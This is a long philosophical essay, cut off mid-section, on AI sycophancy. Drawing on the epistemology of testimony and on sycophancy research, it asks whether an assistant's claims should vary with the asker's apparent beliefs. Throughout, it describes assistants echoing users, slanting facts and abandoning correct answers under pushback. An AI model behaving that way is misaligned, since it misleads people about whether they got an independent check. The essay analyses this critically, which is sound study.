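# Should an AI's assertions be insensitive to what the asker appears to believe?

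## Testimony, assertion and answers that follow the asker

People who ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions often reveal what they already think, and the answers tend to lean the same way. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Philosophers have spent much longer studying a related problem, namely when a person may believe something simply because someone else said it. Whether an assistant's answer should vary with the asker's opinion is a question for both fields.

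The economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate the problem with two short conversations about intermittent fasting. Both askers want to know what the evidence shows, and the research is the same in both cases. The first is hopeful and seeks confirmation that fasting has a lot of scientific backing. The AI replies that the evidence is quite encouraging, with clear benefits for weight and metabolic markers. The second has read that fasting is mostly a fad and does nothing that ordinary dieting doesn't. The AI tells her that she is right to be sceptical, that studies comparing fasting with standard calorie restriction find no clear advantage, and that the case looks weak. It tells both askers that long-term effects are still under study.

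An answer is "dependent on the asker" if its content or confidence changes with what the person asking appears to believe, while the question stays the same. Describing an answer this way doesn't imply that the change was a good or bad idea.

### What changes, and what prompts the change

Several parts of an AI's answer can change depending on who is asking. The most obvious is the claim itself, such as whether fasting works. The AI can also make the same claim with different confidence, telling one asker that fasting "probably" helps and another that it "certainly" does. It can also vary its choice of facts, wording and tone.

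The dispute is mainly about an AI's claim and the confidence it expresses. An asker takes both as information, and the claim can be false or the confidence too high or too low for the evidence. Tone is less contentious. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, hold that politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy are not faults in themselves, and it is hard to find anyone who disagrees.

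The choice of facts is harder to classify because to assert something is to claim that it is the case, as a person does when he says that there is beer in the fridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts this with implying something. If someone is asked where John spends the summer and replies "somewhere in Canada", he implies that he doesn't know where in Canada, but he doesn't assert it. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) holds that a speaker asserts only what he explicitly presents as true, and thereby commits himself to it.

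The choice of which facts to include can imply something that no sentence states. Fasting may well help people lose weight and still do no better than an ordinary diet, so the evidence in both replies could be accurate. But the hopeful asker, who heard only about benefits, will infer that there is little to say on the other side. A rule about what a model may assert does not obviously cover this. Selection can also be innocent. The sceptical asker mentioned ordinary dieting herself, so studies that compare it with fasting are relevant to her remark. The two fasting replies differ in more than the facts they select, however, because each ends in a verdict, and "promising" and "weak" are hard to reconcile.

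Askers give themselves away by different cues:

- a stated opinion ("I think fasting is a fad");
- a leading question ("it's been well documented, right?");
- a claim of expertise ("I'm a dietitian, and in my experience...");
- a bare "are you sure?" after the model has answered.

Li and colleagues add emotionally framed claims, appeals to authority, and assumptions stated as fact. These cues are not equally informative. If a dietitian holds an opinion about diets, that is some reason to think it true, provided she really is a dietitian. "Are you sure?" contains no rival answer or argument. It suggests only that the asker has doubts, and perhaps not even that, since she may ask everyone the same question.

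### Terms from the theory of knowledge

In philosophy, testimony is a statement offered as information, which the hearer may believe because the speaker said it. Robin Hill, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that people say they know their birthday because their parents told them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a stricter definition by C. A. J. Coady, on which a speaker testifies only if he is competent to speak truly on the matter and his statement really is evidence for it. Critics reply that a person who is hopeless on a subject can still testify about it, just badly. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In the first, a speaker testifies when he means to convey information by what he communicates. In the second, a communication is testimony when a hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information.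 A chatbot's output might count as testimony in the second sense, whether or not the chatbot intends to convey information.

Philosophers also disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, say she needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these cannot themselves come from testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, say she may believe a speaker, such as a stranger giving directions to her hotel, as long as she has no good reason for doubt. Answers that depend on what the asker appears to believe are a problem on both views. The dependence can weaken the positive reasons that reductionists require, and once the hearer knows about it, it can give her a reason for doubt.

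Such a reason for doubt is a defeater, meaning information that removes a hearer's justification for believing what the speaker told her. For example, someone who believes that a friend is an unreliable witness has a defeater for what that friend says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer actually has, from normative ones, which are doubts she ought to have given her evidence, whether or not she has them. If the hopeful asker sees the answer the sceptic received, she has evidence that the assistant would have agreed with the opposite opinion, so she arguably ought to doubt its answer to her even if she doesn't.

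Reliability is the share of a source's statements of a given kind that are true. Friends are usually very good at reporting which music they like and often less good on politics, so a single figure for their reliability means little. When a source's answers depend on the asker, its reliability also depends on who asks. For example, an assistant that echoed everyone would be exactly as reliable as the people who consulted it.

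A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. More formally, it is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person holds it, though the definition does not specify how near counts as "nearby". In the standard example, someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, yet she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper could not easily have gone wrong, because newspapers take care to print such results correctly. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses these two cases to show that a belief can be reliably formed without being safe. He adds the example of a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails at every jump, which is statistically reliable but which nobody should trust.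 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists Pritchard, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa as the foremost defenders of the view that knowledge requires safety.

Sensitivity sounds similar but is different. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain has a sensitive belief that it is raining, because on a dry day she would have seen a dry street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a true belief that is not sensitive. A traveller in the desert sees a mirage and believes there is water at that spot, and by chance there is. He would have seen the same mirage and believed the same thing if there had been no water.

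A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. For example, a man may believe that no demon is deceiving him about everything. If there are no demons, his belief could not easily have been false, so it is safe. But he would still hold it if a demon were deceiving him, so it is not sensitive. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, largely because of such cases. Under that requirement, a man could know that he has hands but not that he isn't the handless victim of a demon, which is an odd combination.

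In everyday English, an answer that shifts with the asker's opinion is "sensitive" to that opinion, but below the word has only its epistemological sense of tracking the truth. The two senses can conflict. If the assistant simply follows the asker, a hopeful asker would hear that fasting works even if it were useless, so her belief would not be sensitive in the technical sense.

### What counts as sycophancy

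A model can reasonably shift its answers somewhat towards the asker's view. A model that ignored a correction from someone who plainly knew better would be a poor assistant. Researchers have not settled when such a shift becomes sycophancy.

In ordinary English, "sycophancy" suggests insincere praise of the powerful by someone with something to gain. Most AI research has dropped the motive, which nobody can observe in a model, and kept the behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition works well for arithmetic but is less useful where nobody knows the truth, or where the truth is a matter of degree, as it is with fasting.

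One fix is to compare the answer with what the model's own evidence supports. Cheng and Reshidi do this in an economic model of how companies set their assistants' answers. They call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the asker's prior expectation than the model's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. Suppose an asker expects fasting to take off 2 kilograms, and the model's best estimate, after taking that expectation into account, is 6. Then an answer of 6 is honest, 4 is sycophantic and 8 is exaggerated. Because the estimate already reflects the asker's expectation, that expectation gives no further reason to move the answer towards 2.

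Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as a model's shift from the answer it would otherwise give towards a mistaken belief that the user offers without support. They also insist that such shifts be judged by the support available at the time, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can turn out true. The definition fits this test a little awkwardly, because it excludes a model that gives way to an unsupported opinion that happens to be correct, even though that model has made the same mistake.

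Li and colleagues go further and do not require factual error at all. On their account a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

- the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of herself;
- the model shifts towards that cue, whether by open agreement or by quietly building on the assumption behind it;
- the shift costs something in accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction, beyond what politeness or genuine agreement would justify.

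To apply the last condition, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different. The fasting replies probably fail this test, because such an advisor would have told both people that fasting helps with weight and that it seems to do no better than an ordinary diet. The definition therefore has the advantage of catching one-sided selections of accurate facts. But applying it requires knowing how far an honest advisor would adjust what she says to the person in front of her, which is the question in dispute.

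Other researchers define sycophancy without asking whether the agreement is warranted. For their experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, and compare it with a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives. This is a sensible way to isolate the effects of affirmation, but under this definition, warmly agreeing with someone who is right would also be sycophantic.

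In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers to measure the extent of the disagreement. They sorted the behaviours in the papers by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Most of the papers, 44, covered models openly giving in to the user on checkable claims. Only 11 covered models carrying on without correcting the user's error.

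They then asked 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The average ranking was very stable, with a consistency score of 0.96 out of 1, but the score for any single expert was only 0.18, so few experts individually share the collective view. The behaviour ranked most sycophantic was changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back.

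Experts rated implicitly favouring a user's position, for instance through selective evidence or slanted hedging, about as sycophantic as openly agreeing with it (averages of 1.20 and 1.13). For behaviour towards the person, they gave open flattery and the like an average of 1.15, but deference through tone or softened feedback only 0.14. Ye and colleagues set apart two items as ambiguous. One was a model whose expressed confidence mirrors the user's certainty whatever the evidence, which is a central case for anyone who wants to rely on the answer.

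This disagreement affects how models rank. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. Both tests could be right, since they measure different behaviours under the same name.

The most useful definition of sycophancy for judging answers as information is close to Cheng and Reshidi's. An answer is sycophantic if it depends on the asker more than the asker's belief justifies as evidence. The sycophancy is factual when the claim at issue is true or false, rather than a matter of taste or a compliment. Even this definition assumes that an answer may treat the asker's belief as evidence, which not everyone accepts.

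There are four main positions on how an assistant should treat what the asker appears to believe. The first is that it should ignore the belief and assert the same things with the same confidence whichever way the asker leans. The second is that the belief is evidence, and the answer should change exactly as much as that evidence warrants. The third is that the assistant should fit its answer to the asker, because what it is proper to tell someone depends partly on what she already knows and what she needs the answer for. The fourth is that an AI's answers are not testimony, and people should treat them more like a thermometer reading, a comparison Pritchard draws.

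## The case for answers that ignore what the asker believes

Suppose someone who thinks fasting is better than an ordinary diet asks an assistant whether she is right, and it says yes. If it would have agreed whatever the studies had found, she learns nothing about fasting from its answer. This is the core of the case for the invariance rule, under which what a model asserts, and how confidently, must not vary with the asker's apparent belief.

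The rule only forbids a model from changing its answer because of what the asker appears to believe. The model can still be gentle with one person and brisk with another, or explain the same finding differently to a nurse and a teenager. It can also change its answer when the asker produces a study or an argument, because that gives it something new to assess. Contradicting people for the sake of it breaks the rule too, since an assistant that disputed every opinion would be as uninformative as one that endorsed them all.

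Assistants sometimes contradict people, so the argument must also cover a model that follows the asker's beliefs only some of the time. The methods for this come from an older problem about experts.

### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing specialists to trust when she can't judge the subject herself. He gives a counterexample to the method of counting how many colleagues agree with each specialist: a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, but their agreement adds no evidence to his word, however many of them there are. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person is no reason to believe it more firmly if all four only passed on what they had heard.

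Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a statement is how much more probable the statement is if the claim at issue is true than if it is false, and it measures how strongly the statement supports the claim. A hearer multiplies her prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves her where she was. Call the claim H, the guru X and the follower Y. The ratio for both of them believing H is the product of two fractions:

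P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

× P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

The upper line is the support from the guru alone, and the lower line is what the follower adds. A blind follower believes H whenever the guru does, so both probabilities in the lower line are 1 and the follower contributes a factor of 1.

Even a follower who sometimes disagrees with his guru may add no evidence when he agrees. Suppose he agrees 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, but is no more likely to do so when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. The two probabilities are still equal, so they cancel. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first is right. He might have reached his view independently, as a second eyewitness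 does, or he might have listened to the first person's reasons, thought of objections that person had missed, and found that the objections fail.

Adam Elga thinks that people should move towards the views of equally competent people who disagree with them, while Thomas Kelly thinks that they may sometimes stand firm. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, note that both philosophers give extra weight to further opinions only if these are independent of the ones already counted. They give the example of a man who checks his answer to a maths exercise against those of three equally able colleagues. The colleagues seem to be split two to one, until he learns that one of the two copied from the other.

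An assistant that echoes the asker's beliefs is like the follower in Goldman's example, with the asker as the guru. The main difference is that in Goldman's example an outsider counts how many people agree, whereas here the asker consults the assistant directly. If anything, that makes the agreement easier to overrate, because the asker hears her own opinion in better prose, perhaps with studies she didn't know about, and it sounds like a separate judgement. She may well learn something from the studies, if they are real and fairly chosen, but she learns nothing from the assistant's agreement.

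Once she knows this, she has a defeater. Goldman's paper describes a similar case, in which a man rests in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

Assuming that an assistant's answer is independent is a poor default, especially for somebody who has just told it what she thinks. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another unless she has evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field share influences too often for this to be a good default.

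### What an echo costs the asker

A simple calculation shows how much it matters if an assistant sometimes echoes the asker. Suppose the assistant's own judgement on some kind of yes-or-no question is right with probability r = 0.9, but with probability s it ignores that judgement and echoes the asker. Now suppose the asker says she thinks p is true, and the assistant says p.

If p is true, the assistant says so whenever it echoes, and also whenever it doesn't echo and judges correctly. The probability of that is s + (1 − s)r. If p is false, it says p when it echoes or when its own judgement is mistaken, with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − r). The likelihood ratio of its "p" is therefore:

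[s + (1 − s)r] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − r)]

If the assistant never echoes the asker's belief, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If it echoes half the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73. If it always echoes, the ratio is 1.

Suppose an asker is 60 percent confident of p, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the assistant never echoes her belief, its agreement should raise her odds to 13.5 to 1, or about 93 percent. If it echoes her half the time, her odds should rise only to about 2.6 to 1, or 72 percent. An asker who doesn't know about the echoing will raise her confidence to 93 percent anyway.

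| How often the assistant echoes | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | An asker at 60% should rise to | Chance that it disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 93% | 42% |
| 10% of the time | 4.8 | 88% | 38% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 81% | 32% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 72% | 21% |
| 75% | 1.26 | 65% | 11% |
| Always | 1 | 60% | 0% |

Most of the damage occurs at low rates of echoing. An assistant that echoes the asker only one time in ten loses almost half of its likelihood ratio. Its agreement was valuable only while false agreement was rare, and this much echoing nearly doubles the rate of false agreement, from 10 to 19 percent, while raising true agreement only from 90 to 91 percent.

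Making the assistant more knowledgeable hardly helps. Even if its judgement were never wrong, the ratio would be only 1/s, which is 2 for an assistant that echoes the asker half the time. The asker who was 60 percent confident could then rise to 75 percent, just three points more than with an assistant whose judgement fails one time in ten.

Echoing makes the assistant's disagreement rarer but doesn't weaken it as evidence. The assistant contradicts the asker only when it isn't echoing, so it says "not p" with probability (1 − s)r if p is false and (1 − s)(1 − r) if p is true. The factor (1 − s) cancels, leaving a likelihood ratio of 9 against p for any assistant that doesn't echo all the time. For the assistant here, that is about five times the likelihood ratio of a "yes". On hearing "no", the asker at 60 percent should fall to about 14 percent, exactly as she would with an assistant that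 never echoed.

The invariance rule covers confidence as well as content, for the same reason. If a model uses "certainly" with askers who sound certain and "probably" with those who sound unsure, regardless of the evidence, then the choice of word carries no information about the claim.

Whether echoing makes an assistant less accurate depends on how often askers are right. If they are right 60 percent of the time, an assistant that would be right 90 percent of the time using its own judgement drops to 75 percent when it echoes them half the time. If the askers are specialists who are right 95 percent of the time, an assistant that always echoes them is right more often than one that uses its own judgement, and it would score higher on a test that counts correct answers. Yet every specialist would leave exactly as confident as she arrived. The argument for invariance is therefore about information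 rather than accuracy, and it is strongest when the asker wants a check on her own view.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant echoes people as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. That may be false, since strong evidence against a view could make a model less willing to go along with it. A model that echoed half of the correct opinions but only a fifth of the mistaken ones would, in Goldman's terms, discriminate a little. Overall, it would be about 3.4 times as likely to agree with a correct opinion as with a mistaken one, and the asker's confidence could rise to 84 percent.

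Experimenters can partly measure whether a model's answers depend on the user's beliefs by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* adds a wrong belief to the question ("I think the answer is X") and checks whether the model moves towards it. Questions that the model gets wrong either way cancel out, so only the errors that appear with the belief count against it. This tests only half of the invariance rule, because a model that finds the right answer only after the user suggests it also breaks the rule. Catching that would require a test that also adds correct beliefs.

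### Coady's objection

David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who defined testimony) argued in 2006 that Goldman's principle is not generally true. As Alves and Posselt explain his argument, someone who merely repeats an expert may have chosen that expert well. Sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record may believe whatever he predicts. They know nothing about the weather that he doesn't, but in Coady's phrase they can be bad forecasters and still be good judges of forecasters. Their agreement is then a reason to trust him, and so to believe the forecast.

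An invented example shows that he is right about such cases. Suppose a forecaster is either good, and right 90 percent of the time, or a fraud, and right half the time. A listener thinks the two are equally likely and that there is a 50 percent chance of frost. If the forecaster predicts frost, she should be 70 percent confident of it. Then a neighbour, who accepts 80 percent of good forecasters' predictions but only 20 percent of frauds', repeats the forecast. Her confidence should rise to 82 percent, even though he hasn't checked the weather himself.

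The example is consistent with Goldman's formula, which is ordinary probability theory. From the listener's point of view, the neighbour is not a non-discriminating reflector, because he has a 59 percent chance of repeating the forecast if it is right and only a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. It would be a mistake to assume that anyone who copies does so indiscriminately. If the listener already knows that the forecaster is good, she should be 90 percent confident on the forecast alone, and the neighbour's agreement adds no further support.

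In principle, a model's agreement could be evidence of the asker's competence, if the model sided only with people who knew their subject. But a model usually learns about the asker's competence from the asker. If it defers to an asker because she says she is a dietitian, its agreement gives her no new information. If it agrees because her reasoning is good, it has assessed that reasoning, so its agreement does more than repeat her view. And if it agrees with dietitians and cranks alike, its agreement isn't evidence of anyone's competence.

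So Coady's objection limits Goldman's argument but doesn't defeat it. The argument counts fully against an assistant that echoes indiscriminately, and less against one that is selective about whom it follows. It also allows a model to move towards an asker's view for good reasons. A strict invariance rule requires the further premise that a judgement made separately is worth more to the asker than one that already includes her own.

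### Judges who decide separately

Dellsén defends something close to that addition in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. He calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other experts' acceptance of it doesn't directly influence her own. She may still listen to their evidence and arguments, as long as she evaluates these herself. Dellsén argues that agreement among autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth, so autonomy benefits the people who consult them. He doesn't claim that it makes the expert herself more reliable, since she would be right at least as often if she followed equally good colleagues.

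Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having some disease, and two doctors are each right 80 percent of the time about whether he has it. If they decide separately and both say that he has it, the probability that he does is about 94 percent. If one copies the other, it is 80 percent, the same as with a single doctor. However, doctors who decide separately agree less often, in 68 percent of cases instead of all of them. Dellsén accepts that drawbacks of this kind, including slower agreement, can sometimes outweigh the benefit.

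His general proof compares two groups of experts. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the members accept a claim by what that probability would be if they accepted it independently. He then makes two assumptions: that each expert is as likely to accept the claim as her counterpart in the other group, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the claim given that everyone accepts it is:

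P(claim) × P(all accept it, if it is true) / P(all accept it)

Under the assumptions, the numerator is the same for both groups. The more dependent group is more likely to agree overall, so its denominator is larger and its agreement is weaker evidence.

Dellsén's result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the dependent group agrees more often overall but no more often on truths, all its extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If Dellsén had instead assumed that the groups were equally likely to agree on falsehoods, the same algebra would have favoured the dependent group. *Value of independence between experts*, a reply to Dellsén, raises this problem and offers a different defence of autonomy. It argues that groups are less likely to accept a claim in error when they examine it from a larger number of critical viewpoints, and that an expert who simply defers does not contribute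 her own.

Dellsén has a weaker version of the second assumption, which allows the dependent group to be more likely to agree on truths, provided that its greater dependence outweighs this advantage. The two doctors meet that condition. The pair in which one copies the other is more likely to agree on a correct diagnosis, 80 percent versus 64 percent, but five times as likely to agree on a wrong one. Copying without checking generally has this effect, but discussion may not, because colleagues can catch each other's mistakes.

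An assistant that echoes the asker copies her belief without checking it, and leaves unused whatever the model knows that she doesn't. Consulting more assistants is an inefficient remedy. Suppose an asker who is 60 percent confident consults three assistants, each of which echoes half the time, and their echoes and errors are unrelated. If all three agree with her, her confidence should rise to about 88 percent, less than the 93 percent she could reach if a single assistant that never echoed agreed with her. In practice, different models probably share some errors, which would make the three agreements even weaker evidence.

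Dellsén also answers the objection that ignoring an informed opinion is irrational. Linda Zagzebski argues that someone who trusts her own judgement must, to be consistent, trust others who are just as capable and careful. Dellsén is willing to grant this for belief, but points out that people don't always ask experts what they believe all things considered. A patient who wants a second opinion may ask the doctor to set the first diagnosis aside and judge from the symptoms and test results alone. The doctor may privately give her colleague's diagnosis a lot of weight, but if she let it influence her report, the patient could easily count that diagnosis twice.

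The invariance rule can work the same way. It applies to what a model asserts, so a model that leaves the asker's opinion out of its answer isn't treating that opinion as worthless. The asker already has the opinion and can combine it with the answer herself. The analogy holds only if she knows, as the patient does, what kind of answer she is getting. If she thinks the assistant considered everything she told it, she may give the answer too much weight or too little.

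### What askers lose, and what they are owed

An assistant that presents an asker's own opinion as an independent assessment also wrongs her, even if the opinion is true, because it misleads her about what it has done. She wanted a check on her opinion, and she can't tell from the answer that she didn't get one. The wrong is clearest when she relies on the answer for something important, such as whether to stop taking a medicine.

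Over time, the harm may go beyond particular false beliefs. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, warns that sycophantic AI can damage people's abilities. The ability to notice one's own mistakes is plainly at risk, since people often notice them only when somebody objects. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, sees a huge risk that people will turn to these models by default instead of to other people. Another interviewee says that people learn from friction with others, even though it is unpleasant.

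These are warnings about what could happen, and they mostly concern personal advice, where there may be no fact for the model to get right. They also support something weaker than invariance, because an assistant that gave an asker's opinion exactly the weight it deserved as evidence would still contradict her often enough to provide some friction.

The argument from fairness is that two people who ask the same factual question seem to have an equal claim to the facts, even if one of them guessed wrong beforehand. In the echo calculation, an assistant that echoes the asker half the time tells the truth 95 percent of the time to askers who already lean the right way, but only 45 percent of the time to those who lean the wrong way. Without the echo, both groups would hear the truth 90 percent of the time. Echoing therefore makes answers slightly more accurate for people who needed little help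 and much less accurate for those who needed it most.

In a Big Think article, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, describes a similar aim as a major unsolved problem: making language models more factually reliable, so that they "report the same set of facts to all users". He presents this as a matter of reliability, not fairness. An assistant that told everyone the same falsehood would treat them equally but would not be reliable. Fairness is a reason for giving everyone the same answer only if that answer is also as accurate as the developer can make it.

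People can also disagree about what it means to treat a dietitian and a beginner equally when they ask the same question. It could mean giving them the same verdict, or it could mean weighing everyone's opinion by the same standard, which may lead to different verdicts. A judge who gives more weight to an expert witness than to a bystander isn't being unfair to the bystander. But the bystander isn't relying on the judge to find out what happened, whereas the beginner is relying on the assistant for the facts. If the dietitian's experience does bear on the question, the beginner has as much reason as she does to want an answer that takes it into account.

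## The case for treating the asker's belief as evidence

A dietitian who has watched hundreds of clients try fasting has information that no published trial contains. If she tells an assistant that she now doubts the diet, her doubt is some evidence against it. The proportion rule lets an answer change with the asker's belief, but only as much as the belief justifies as evidence. Its supporters think the answer should change that much, because ignoring the belief discards information.

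The general principle here is the principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap put forward in 1947. As the philosopher Schurz formulates it, anyone estimating the probability of a hypothesis should take into account all the relevant evidence available to her. Part of its appeal is practical, in that a careful reasoner can't expect free evidence to make her decisions worse. She can always decide as she would have without it.

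*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure of sycophancy on the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. Many opinions are hardly evidence, because people are about as likely to hold them whether they are true or false (a likelihood ratio close to 1). But people tend to be reliable about things they can observe for themselves, such as how their knee responds to stairs or which street in their town floods.

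People can have useful information that an AI lacks, even when the AI is better at the task. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

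Sometimes the asker can't say what her information is. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of chicken-sexers, who according to philosophical lore can tell male chicks from female ones fairly reliably without being able to explain how. A model that counted only stated reasons as evidence would have to disregard their judgments.

### An adviser who lacks what you know

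In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) asks how a person should use an adviser's opinion. He begins with a weather forecaster he trusts completely. If she gives rain a probability of 60 percent, so does he. He calls this treating her as an expert.

Now suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. It would be silly for him to adopt her figure, but also wasteful to ignore her, since she knows far more about the weather than he does. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser in this role a guru, though she has little in common with the guru in Goldman's example, whose followers simply copy him. If P is one's own probability, P′ the adviser's, H the claim and X the extra information that one has and she lacks, the two kinds of deference are:

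Expert: P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Guru: P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H, given X)

People who consult an AI are often in the cloud-seeder's position. Suppose a woman takes an unusual medicine and wants to know whether fasting is safe for her. The model's general opinion about fasting is like the 5 percent forecast. She needs an opinion that accounts for her medicine, and she can't work that out herself because she doesn't know how the medicine interacts with fasting. The model may have that information. If it uses what she has told it, it can give her the opinion she ought to defer to.

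This is a strong argument for using the facts that askers supply, but the invariance rule already allows that. To show that a model should also give weight to an asker's belief, supporters of the proportion rule need Elga's account of partial deference. He thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, because he would stop trusting even a trusted forecaster if she predicted a rain of eggplants. On his account, a person should defer to an imperfect adviser in proportion to how likely she would be to be right if the two of them disagreed. The person should estimate that likelihood from things like her training and track record, setting aside their own reasoning about the disputed question. The rule covers advisers who are better than, worse than or equal to the person they advise.

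Elga uses a horse race to argue that you should give the opinion of an equally good judge as much weight as your own. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, disagree about which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70 percent confident that you were right. Then after many such disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge, without ever having checked who won a race. That would be absurd, so you should have been only 50 percent confident each time. By the same reasoning, if an asker's record on some kind of question is as good as a model's, the model can't discount her opinion merely because she disagrees with it.

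The rule doesn't require a model to take every opinion seriously. Elga discusses two friends who split a modest restaurant bill, where one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. They may be equally good at arithmetic, but the one whose answer looks insane probably made the mistake. A model can likewise give almost no weight to an asker's claim that the earth is flat.

### Grounds and bare opinions

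An asker may give grounds for her view ("the notice on the gate said closed until May") or only the view itself ("I think it's closed"). Philosophers of disagreement treat these very differently. Elga notes that everyone agrees one should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. The dispute is over how far someone should change his view merely because another person disagrees, when he either doesn't know her reasons or knows them and finds them unconvincing.

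When an asker gives her grounds, the model can assess them directly. Her opinion then adds little, because it rests on the same grounds, and counting both in full would count the same evidence twice. The opinion may still suggest that the model has misjudged the grounds. Suppose a dietitian and a model read the same trial and draw opposite conclusions. On Elga's "equal weight" view, the model should move halfway toward her conclusion if it rates her an equally good judge of trials. On Kelly's "right reasons" view, whoever assessed the trial correctly may keep their conclusion. That view is hard to use as a guide, because the dietitian and the model each judge their own assessment to be correct.

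An asker's opinion can be evidence even when she gives no reasons for it. Much of the literature on disagreement assumes that both people have the same evidence, but an asker and an AI almost never do. Easwaran and colleagues drop this assumption and treat another person's degree of confidence as evidence in its own right. When the evidence differs, even the right-reasons view doesn't justify ignoring the asker, because her opinion is a sign of evidence the model hasn't seen, even if it has assessed its own evidence perfectly.

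In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) borrow a distinction between database expertise, which is having more information, and analyst expertise, which is interpreting information better. A resident has database expertise about her street, while a specialist may have both kinds about her field.

An opinion is much weaker evidence if it comes from sources that the model has already used. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this by treating a person's evidence and an AI's as two collections of clues that may overlap. When the AI already has every clue the person has, their formula gives her opinion a weight of zero. Someone who thinks fasting is a fad because she read a popular article about the main trials is probably close to this case, but if she thinks fasting gives her migraines, she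 is drawing on experience that no published study covers. The proportion rule therefore matters most on questions about the asker's own life and work, and much less on questions that anyone could look up.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Even a model that weighs an asker's belief perfectly can mislead her. Suppose she tells the model she thinks her town's market will be open on a public holiday, but published listings indicate that it will be closed. She is right about such things 70 percent of the time, and the model, which relies on the listings, is right 90 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, and without their evidence the market would be as likely to be open as closed.

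The model's evidence favours not-p by 9 to 1, and her belief favours p by 7 to 3. Since the two are independent, the correct odds of not-p are 9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7, or nearly 4 to 1. As a probability:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

Easwaran and colleagues defend this kind of multiplication as a general shortcut for learning from other people's opinions. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give not-p only 60 percent. Averaging does even worse when the asker and the model agree. If both had favoured p, the average would be 80 percent, which is lower than the model's own confidence even though a second independent source supported p. Multiplying would give 95 percent.

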